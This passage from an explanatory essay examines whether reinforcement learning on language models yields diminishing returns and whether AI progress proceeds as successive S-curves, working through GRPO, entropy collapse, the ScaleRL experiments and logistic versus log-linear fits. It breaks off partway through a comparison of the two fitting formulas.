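# Diminishing returns in reinforcement learning for language models, and whether AI progress runs in successive S-curves

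## What does it mean to say that AI progress is a series of S-curves?

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off towards a ceiling. People who study technology have long used it to describe how a single invention improves, and many now apply it to artificial intelligence. In their view, each method of improving AI systems yields small gains at first, then large ones, then diminishing ones, and the field keeps advancing because a new method takes over as the old one slows.

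The current debate is about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a language model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make rewarded attempts more likely. Much of the improvement in language models since late 2024 has come from applying RL to models already trained on a very large body of text. If the gains from RL are shrinking, AI progress might be heading for a plateau, or the shrinking gains might matter very little because RL is only one S-curve in a series. People on both sides often argue from the same charts, and they disagree partly because they interpret the axes differently.

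### How a model comes to reason

A language model starts as a neural network with random settings. During pretraining, developers feed it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjust it to predict the next token from the ones before. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call this the most compute-intensive stage of building a model, where compute means the amount of calculation the chips perform. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues text in the style of its training data, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

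Developers track pretraining with a number called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm; then do the same for every token and average. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the average, one in ten contributes 2.30, and one in a hundred 4.61, so lower is better. The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. It equals the entropy of the text (the uncertainty that no predictor could remove) plus a term for how far the model's probabilities are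 from the true ones, and training can shrink only that last term. Pretraining therefore has a floor by construction, though the formula gives no hint of how far off it is.

Researchers disagree about how much the loss matters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards it as the main number to track. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. But people use models for practical tasks, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that RL and better data can improve performance on those tasks without changing the loss.

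Developers usually begin post-training, the stage after pretraining, by showing the base model curated examples of requests and good answers. They may then use RL from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Mathematics and programming allow a cleaner reward, because a program can check whether the final answer is right or whether the code passes its tests. This is called RL with verifiable rewards, and the dispute over diminishing returns is about this kind of RL. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program checks them, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts. Pretraining gives every token a weight of one, whatever its quality, in the notation of Wang and colleagues, whereas RL sets the weight according to the reward. RL also trains the model on its own attempts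 instead of other people's text.

RL of this kind mostly trains the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, trace the chain of thought to work in 2022 that obtained it by prompting alone. They also show that accuracy and response length rose together during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model whose developers applied RL directly to a base model. Longer responses require more inference compute, the computation used to run a model, because the model must compute every token. The essay *o1 a technical primer* describes the change as a new kind of exchange, in which a longer chain of thought turns inference compute into better decisions, whereas pretraining turns training compute into better predictions.

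An example gives some feeling for the quantities. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with results on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems. With one attempt per problem o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%, so the extra nine points cost 64 times the inference compute. (Researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It is a more generous measure, since it counts a success even if nobody could have picked out the right attempt.)

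### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

f(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

L is the ceiling, which f approaches but never passes. The midpoint x₀ is where f reaches half of L and climbs fastest. The steepness k determines how wide the climb is, with f taking about 4.4/k units of x to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 100, the midpoint 5 and the steepness 1. Then f is 12 at x = 3, 50 at x = 5, 88 at x = 7 and 98 at x = 9, so successive two-unit steps in x add 38 points, 38 points and 10 points. Past the midpoint, f keeps rising, but each additional point takes a larger increase in x.

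For training runs, researchers usually let x be the logarithm of compute. With C for compute and C₀ for the compute at the midpoint, the formula becomes

f(C) = L / (1 + (C₀/C)^k)

and the expense is easier to see. With k = 1, a run needs nine times the midpoint compute to reach 90% of the ceiling and 99 times to reach 99%. A base model can often solve some of the problems before any RL at all, so in practice the formula also needs a starting level.

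No model can score more than 100% on a test, so a curve that flattens near the top may only mean that the test has become too easy. By 2024, OpenAI considered two popular mathematics tests useless for telling the best models apart. For longer comparisons, people therefore use measures without a fixed maximum. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

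### Returns to compute and progress over time

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for RL and one against the compute used for thinking. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so even a straight line would show diminishing returns, because each equal gain in accuracy would require multiplying the compute by the same factor. Seven months later, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3, its next major reasoning model, had used another order of magnitude of both kinds of compute and still made clear gains, which is also consistent with diminishing returns.

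The line is score = a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds b points. Starting from one unit of compute, the first b points require nine more units, the next b points require 90, and the next 900. The gain from one additional unit is about 0.43b/C, so at ten times the compute, a further unit adds a tenth as much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly described a similar relationship in February 2025, writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it. The web page *LLM progress* reproduces the passage.

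"Diminishing returns" can mean two different things. Each additional *unit* of compute may improve performance less than the one before, which is true all along a rising straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Or each further *multiple* of compute, such as each doubling, may improve performance less, which happens on the upper part of an S-curve plotted on the same axis. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, showing that gains require ever more compute isn't enough to show that a ceiling is approaching. That argument also needs evidence that the line is flattening.

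So far, this section has described how capability changes with compute for one method. Most people picture AI progress as the whole field's capability over time, and that curve can have a different shape. In May 2025, Redwood Research cited an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train leading models had been growing 4.5-fold a year, and guessed that it would grow 3.5-fold a year in the years ahead. At 3.5-fold, a model on the line above gains about 0.54b points every year, even though each additional unit of compute adds less capability than the last. This steady progress can continue as long as someone is willing and able to keep multiplying spending on compute.

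Algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute, adds to this. Redwood Research put it, by eyeballing, at perhaps another 4.5-fold a year. Together with the growth in compute, that makes the field advance as if its compute grew about 16-fold a year, or 1.2b points a year on the same line. If the growth in hardware stopped and methods somehow kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by nearly half, to about 0.65b points a year, without any method having hit a ceiling.

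The reverse can also happen. Returns to one method can flatten while overall progress over time continues at about the same rate, because gains from another source have increased. It therefore matters which curve a piece of evidence describes. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of how much compute RL gains require are about returns to a method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found a speed-up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, is about progress over time, so both could be right.

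### From larger models to longer thinking

Between 2018 and 2023 the main way to get a better language model was to pretrain a larger one on more text, and OpenAI increased its pretraining about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, dates the first famous prediction that progress would end to March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and a second round to late 2024, when news reports described a slowdown at the leading companies. OpenAI had already released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, expected reasoning to define 2025 while pretraining ran into diminishing returns, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in August its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented a single system that answers quickly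 or thinks at length as the question requires. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) saw the models of late 2025 as an inflection point at which many much harder coding problems suddenly opened up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Then pretraining began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In late 2026 the older method is therefore improving alongside the newer one, which doesn't quite fit an account in which methods take turns.

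### The argument in four premises

A paradigm, in this debate, is a way of turning effort and compute into capability, with its own curve of returns. Pretraining is one and RL on reasoning is another. Spelled out, the S-curve view comes to this:

1. RL on a fixed model flattens. If a model's size, architecture and pretraining stay the same, each further multiple of RL compute eventually buys less, and performance approaches a ceiling.
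2. Every other paradigm flattens in the same way.
3. So far, new paradigms have arrived in time to keep overall growth going.
4. They will go on doing so.

People draw opposite conclusions from this material. Some expect a plateau. They accept that RL and everything else flattens, and they deny that a replacement will turn up when the field needs one. They can grant that replacements arrived in the past but attribute this to luck. Perhaps reasoning models arrived just as gains from pretraining were running out, and the field narrowly escaped a slowdown. But the flattening of RL alone doesn't imply a plateau, because the first premise covers only RL on a fixed base model. A company that has exhausted RL on one base model can pretrain a better one and apply RL to that, so a plateau for the field requires pretraining to have stalled as well.

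They also depend on the flattening coming soon, and the premise doesn't specify when that will happen. Redwood Research, for example, expected performance on practical software tasks to keep rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute for at least two or three more orders of magnitude.

Others expect growth to continue because they expect a new method to take over when the current one flattens. Their conclusion doesn't depend on flattening, since growth would be even easier if methods never flattened, and they mention it mainly to say that it doesn't matter. They usually base their expectation on past progress. Redwood Research observed that METR's time horizon had risen surprisingly smoothly through the shift to reasoning models, although the source of the gains had probably changed, and suggested that many separate improvements average out into a steady trend. It is also plausible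 that researchers have little reason to develop alternatives while one method works well, so there may be neglected ideas to pursue when it stops working. However, language models have so far gone through only one clear shift between paradigms, and the recent recovery of pretraining makes even that one less clear. Because this is so little evidence, people also look at the history of other technologies.

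The phrase "in time" also allows for an outcome between a plateau and growth at the usual rate. If each paradigm adds the same amount of capability, L, before it levels off, and a new one arrives every D years, the S-curves add up to a slightly wavy line that climbs L/D a year on average. If the gaps between paradigms lengthen, or each paradigm adds less than the one before, growth slows even though new methods keep arriving. For growth to speed up, paradigms have to add more capability or arrive more often.

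## Why would reinforcement learning on a fixed model give shrinking gains?

RL with verifiable rewards works by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem, and as the model improves, there is less to compare. Its attempts also tend to become more alike and, on harder problems, much longer. All of this lowers the return on compute, but some of these effects go away when developers write new problems or change the algorithm. The first premise of the S-curve view holds only the model fixed, so it has to allow for those changes.

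### One training step

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, usually 8 or 16. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

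Finally, it adjusts the model to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the step doesn't change the model.

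Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between the average directions of the right and wrong answers. With k right answers in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of 16, it is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.24 when only one is, and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

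If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table gives this probability for groups of 16. Its last column gives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure, using the formula 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of 16 | Attempts needed for one success and one failure |
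|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 50% | 99.997% | 3 |
| 99% | 15% | about 100 |

The success rate on a single problem therefore tends to follow a small S-curve. In the simplest case that Bay and Yearick analyse, the model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of solving a single problem. When the success rate is near zero, most groups contain only wrong answers, and changing the log-odds barely changes the success rate. Around 50%, nearly every group mixes right and wrong answers, and the success rate changes fastest. Once failures are rare, the chance of a mixed group and the effect of each update both shrink in proportion to the failure rate, so each halving of the failure rate takes about twice as many steps as the one before. Training on thousands of problems combines thousands of these curves, and the curves for easy problems flatten first.

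Big-Math is a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers to its problems would produce no update. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 16 answers per problem. As training went on, the model got a growing proportion of problems right every time, and those problems produce no update either.

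Their remedy, dynamic sampling, discards the unanimous groups and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding it as the last of several changes raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam from 42 to 50. But the discarded attempts still use compute. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which describes a system that judges image quality, reports that the same method required 1.87 times as many attempts and about 40% more training time. The paper went back to plain GRPO, in which about 16% of groups had produced no update. Dynamic sampling therefore keeps each update at full size, but an update takes more attempts as the model gets closer to always succeeding or always failing.

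### Bits per attempt

The same problem looks worse in terms of information. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of 50% that is exactly 1 bit, the most it can be. At 0.1% it is 0.011 bits, because the result is nearly always the failure that anyone would have expected, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits. If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model receives 0.0001 bits per token in the best case and about 0.000001 at a success rate of 0.1%.

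Pretraining provides a signal at every token. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with reinforcement learning. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. Ord estimates that a model well into pretraining learns only about 3 bits from each token, because it already predicts most of the text fairly well. That is still 30,000 times the 0.0001 bits per token from reinforcement learning. Across different tasks, he estimates that reinforcement learning is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than pretraining. The upper end applies to tasks on which the model works for a million tokens before it receives any signal of success or failure, and he guesses that the software tasks at the limit of o3's ability were about that long.

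Ord notes that these are limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less than the limit from either method. The limits also make it hard to explain why RL works very well. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, writes that he initially agreed with Ord's reasoning and found the successes of RL mysterious. RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining essentially never does. And training on every token of a model's own successful attempts, as in pretraining, does worse than RL in practice, though it would do better if the number of bits were what mattered.

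Millidge's explanation is that most of what a model learns from predicting a token has little bearing on whether it can complete a given task, so it is mostly noise for that task, while the single bit at the end of an RL attempt is entirely about the task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also concedes in *bits per sample* that the bits from RL are valuable, but adds that they are available only once the model already succeeds reasonably often. Ord partly agrees, noting that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that the inefficiency will make progress narrow, with large gains on the skills that developers train and little improvement elsewhere.

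The reply seems right, and it means we can't infer the value of RL from Ord's ratio. A high ratio alone also wouldn't explain why gains shrink. Suppose RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same amount of learning throughout training. Its curve on a logarithmic compute axis would shift to the right but keep the same shape. The curve flattens only if the useful information per unit of compute falls as training proceeds. This happens on a fixed set of problems, because raising the success rate on a problem from 50% to 99% cuts the information in each attempt about twelvefold, even if the attempts stay the same length.

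### Loss of variety

RL can only reinforce what the model does. Suppose a problem has two valid methods of solution, and the model uses one of them in a tenth of its attempts. A group of 16 attempts will contain no example of that method 19% of the time, while the common method gets most of the reinforcement. If the rare method's share falls to 1%, 85% of groups will miss it, and it has little chance of recovering even if it would work better on harder problems.

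Researchers track this through the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities for the next token are. For one token, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible. The average over the tokens a model writes usually drops early in RL training, which researchers call entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical case, a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps while it stopped exploring.

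Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, turned this into a prediction. They trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, without any measure to preserve entropy. In runs of 2,400 steps, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 both figures were above 93%. Accuracy R and entropy H fitted a simple curve:

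R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Entropy can't go below zero, so the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a model at an entropy of 1 has an accuracy of 33%. Falling to 0.5 takes it to 44%, and using up all the remaining entropy takes it only to 50%. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and used it to predict the next 200. The prediction for final accuracy was off by about 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

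They also worked out why entropy falls. To a first approximation, the change in entropy at each step is minus the covariance between how probable a token already was and how much the update favours it. Rewarding a token the model was already likely to choose lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one raises it. Since a reasonably good model is usually right when it is confident, the covariance stays positive and entropy keeps falling.

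Cui and colleagues note that other work with different models or data found different entropy patterns, so their curve may not imply a ceiling for every fixed model. They attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in language models rather than to an intrinsic limit of RL. Part of the entropy collapse comes from a setting in the algorithm. Most implementations restrict how much one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this upper limit lowers entropy even when the rewards are random and the model has nothing to learn.

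The obvious fix is to raise the upper limit. *DAPO* raised it from 20% to 28%, a change called Clip-Higher, which kept entropy up and added two points on AIME. Cui and colleagues instead limited updates from the few tokens with the highest covariance, using two variants called Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. According to *Recipe* (2025), in the documentation for the open-source training library verl, KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. These models could therefore improve beyond their plateau under plain GRPO. But too much entropy also hurts training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes entropy explosion, in which the model's choices become so random that noise swamps the learning signal.

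More recent work casts doubt on entropy as the thing to measure. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms and found that entropy didn't reliably predict which models would be most accurate. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early in training, and its 7-billion-parameter model still finished with 71% on a standard mathematics test. Failed attempts had higher entropy than successful ones, so entropy falls partly because the models make fewer mistakes. Yet the range of distinct correct methods had narrowed to some extent wherever the researchers could measure it. The loss of variety therefore appears to be real, even if entropy is a poor gauge of it and the 2025 formula doesn't carry over to every algorithm.

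Their experiment also shows how the causes can interact. Training the larger model with Clip-Cov went well until step 3,600, when accuracy was 61%, but by step 4,000 accuracy had fallen to 0.2%. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so nearly all of them failed. Because nearly every group then contained only failed answers, there was almost no training signal to correct the problem. Each combination of algorithm and model size had only one run, so it is hard to say how common such failures are.

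### Used-up tasks and longer attempts

A problem that the model always solves produces no further updates, so a fixed dataset of problems gets used up as the model improves. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested the extreme case by training two small models only on problems that they had solved eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 0.8 points for one model and 3.0 for the other. Yang and colleagues then asked the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in every group of eight, which restored the contrast between right and wrong. The gains rose to 3.4 and 5.5 points. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) restores this contrast by finding rare failed attempts, cutting them off partway, and making the model continue from there.

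New problems help even more. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL and had stopped improving much on its original data. Continuing that training added an average of 0.49 points across six reasoning benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues instead wrote 400 programs that generate unlimited problems and make them harder whenever the model gets 90% right, for example by lengthening the lists in a sorting exercise. Training on these problems added 3.37 points with less than a third of the compute. Both runs started from the same model, so most of the apparent plateau must have come from the way its developers were training it. It was a small model, however, and larger ones may behave differently.

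Harder problems also take longer to attempt. Ord notes that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, while the May 2025 release used about 23,000. Each attempt still produces only one pass-or-fail result, so doubling its length halves the information per token.

Longer attempts increase the compute needed for each RL training step. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A model that gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in steps therefore gains 5 for every tenfold increase in compute. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, its score rises more slowly but still in a straight line, so longer attempts don't create a ceiling.

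### Which causes belong to the model?

The algorithm causes much of the waste from unanimous groups and at least part of the loss of variety, and changes that leave the model alone have reduced both. Controlled comparisons like the ScaleRL experiments can test whether such changes raise the ceiling or just reach it sooner. Developers can replace used-up problems by buying more, and Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a chain of companies that build training tasks for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. This works as long as someone can write tasks that are hard enough and check the answers. It can be expensive. Zeng and colleagues estimate that one well-known set of 103,000 mathematics problems took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to produce.

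Long attempts are harder to deal with because they come with hard tasks. The natural remedy is a denser reward, which gives credit for partial success or judges the reasoning along the way, but the results have been mixed. Yang and colleagues tried three additional rewards on their solved problems. A score from a separate reward model improved both of their models by 0.7 to 1.5 points compared with GRPO. A grade for the quality of the reasoning helped one model and slightly hurt the other, and a bonus for unusual approaches hurt both. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial score.

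The remaining problems are those a fixed model almost never solves. At a success rate of one in a million, only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 answers contains a success, and new tasks of the same difficulty or a better way of weighting the answers cannot do much about that. Easier intermediate tasks may help, and people disagree about whether RL can eventually give a model abilities it lacked at the start. Cui and colleagues found that three algorithms produced the same relation between entropy and accuracy on the same model, and that the constants in this relation changed smoothly with model size. This also suggests that the ceiling depends partly on the model. Millidge thinks RL can move a model only a short distance from where pretraining left it, because it provides so few bits of information. For harder tasks, he says, developers increasingly rely on mid-training, which changes the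 model before RL by training it to predict text that resembles the tasks until it succeeds often enough for RL to work.

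## What shape do the gains take in controlled training runs?

A change to the training algorithm can raise the ceiling on a model's score or help the model reach its ceiling sooner, and you can't tell which from a short run. To separate the two effects, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour) on RL runs, most of which changed one choice at a time, and fitted S-curves to the results. The gains did flatten, as the first premise says, but the level at which they flattened depended on much more than the model.

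### The ScaleRL experiments

Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which the researchers held back 1,000 at random. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems. Every 100 steps it also answered the 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and the share of right answers was its pass rate. The researchers fitted the pass rate R with this curve:

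R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

This is the logistic curve again, where C is the compute spent so far in GPU-hours, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness and C_mid is the midpoint. It starts from R₀, the pass rate before RL, so at the midpoint the model has made half of its eventual gain. Khatri and colleagues state it for a "fixed model and training data", so they hold more constant than the first premise does. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. During roughly the first pass through the problems, the pass rate rose quickly and almost linearly, and it followed the curve only after that.

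They began by testing individual choices on a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Then they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. To test each choice within the recipe, they undid one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In each run, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and compared it with the results from the rest. Finally, they trained the model for 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 64.5%, and results from the second half of the run followed the curve closely.

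This test was easier than it sounds, because the fitted values imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. If its pass rate started at about 20%, the forecast covered a rise of only two points. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that differed by up to 1.5 points, and the researchers allow for an error of two points.

The forecast was still useful, because RL runs often break down before they level off. When Khatri and colleagues tried DeepSeek's published recipe, training became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of answers hit the length limit. The S-curve also did better on the same data than the power law usually fitted in studies of pretraining, A − D/C^B, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling of compute. When fitted to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours,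 the power law put the ceiling at 100%. Without the first 5,000 hours, it put the ceiling at 74%, while the S-curve gave 64.5% both times. The two formulas are nearly identical far above the midpoint, so the S-curve's advantage is that it can also be fitted to the early part of a run, where most of the measurements are.

### A worked example

Suppose the ceiling is 61% and the steepness is 2, which are close to the fitted values for the standard ScaleRL run. The starting pass rate of 20% and the midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours are invented. The formula then gives:

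| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Points gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.4% | |
| 2,000 | 28.2% | 5.8 |
| 4,000 | 40.5% | 12.3 |
| 8,000 | 52.8% | 12.3 |
| 16,000 | 58.6% | 5.8 |
| 32,000 | 60.4% | 1.8 |
| 64,000 | 60.8% | 0.5 |

Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute removes about three quarters of the remaining distance to the ceiling, because that distance shrinks in proportion to 1/C². With a steepness of 1, each doubling would remove only half, and the curve would level off much more slowly. Past the midpoint, then, returns diminish even per doubling of compute, not only per GPU-hour.

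### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues published the fitted values for their longer runs. The table shows four of them, and the last column is calculated from the fits.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours to reach 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard ScaleRL | 61.0% | 2,542 | about 8,000 |
| Same model, batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | about 40,000 |
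| Same model, answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | about 36,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | about 16,000 |

Larger batches and longer answers both raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, and both made the model slower to approach it. If the two batch sizes start from the same pass rate, the larger one falls behind at first and overtakes the smaller only after roughly 40,000 GPU-hours. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch size would have looked better despite its lower ceiling.

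The clearest single change was to use 32-bit precision for the last layer's arithmetic, both when generating answers and when updating the model. This raised the baseline's ceiling from 52% to 61%. In these experiments, the chips that generate answers run different software from the chips that update the model, so the two groups compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Small errors matter because the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities.

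The loss function, which turns rewards into updates, also affected the ceiling. DAPO's loss ignores a token once its probability has moved too far. CISPO's keeps every token but caps its weight, and switching to it raised the baseline's ceiling by a large margin. Changing DAPO's upper limit on how far a probability may rise also changed the ceiling, up to a point. Permanently removing problems that the model solved in at least 90% of its attempts raised the ceiling too.

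Other choices mostly affected speed, including how the algorithm averages over tokens, how it scales the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. PipelineRL, which immediately sends each new version of the model to the chips generating answers, reached a similar ceiling with much less compute. Varying the number of attempts per problem between 8 and 32, with the total number of attempts held constant, gave ceilings between 58.5% and 61%, a spread close to the margin of error. However, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget before it levels off, so a recipe tuned on short runs may be wrong for a long one.

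The gains from individual choices don't simply add together. When Khatri and colleagues undid the precision fix or the change of loss function within the complete ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling moved by no more than two points. Most of the nine-point gain from better precision probably came from repairing a weakness that the rest of ScaleRL also repairs. Removing the precision fix did hurt the larger Scout model, though, so a method that makes no difference in one recipe may be important in another.

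The same 8-billion-parameter model levelled off at 52% under one recipe, at 61% under a better one and at 64.5% with longer answers or larger batches. The ceiling in the first premise therefore depends on the recipe and the set of problems as well as the model. Each model may also have a limit that no recipe could get past, and ScaleRL may already be close to it, but the experiments can't show this because they cover only the recipes that someone thought to try. When a run flattens, that recipe can improve the model little further, but it may be worth trying another before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

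Changing the model improved performance more than any change within the ScaleRL recipe. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute and levelled off about ten points above the standard run. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, so it differs from the smaller model in design as well as size. A developer whose run has levelled off may therefore gain more by switching to a better base model than by continuing the run.

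### An S-curve or a straight line?

Several studies in 2026 fitted a simpler straight line against the logarithm of compute. A line has no ceiling, so the choice seems to matter a great deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced a new reasoning model, reported that the share of training problems the model solved grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. The model's accuracy also rose smoothly on problems it hadn't trained on. But the announcement gives no slope or fitted ceiling in its text and doesn't compare the line with any other curve.

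The two descriptions are compatible over a short range. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derived the line from the S-curve by asking how steep the curve is at a given point:

slope = B × ln 10 × (share of the eventual gain already made) × (distance left to the ceiling)

In the worked example, the slope is 47 points per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint, 10 at 16,000 GPU-hours and 3 at 32,000. The slope changes slowly near the midpoint because the first factor grows as the second shrinks, so a straight line fits the curve well there.

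Until a run has gone well past its midpoint, the data look the same whether or not a ceiling is near. In the worked example, the pass rates at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours are 28.2%, 40.5% and 52.8%. Each doubling of compute adds 12.3 points, so the three results lie on a straight line when compute is plotted on a log scale. Extending that line gives 65.1% at 16,000 hours and 77.4% at 32,000, but the true values are 58.6% and 60.4%.

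In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas on real training runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

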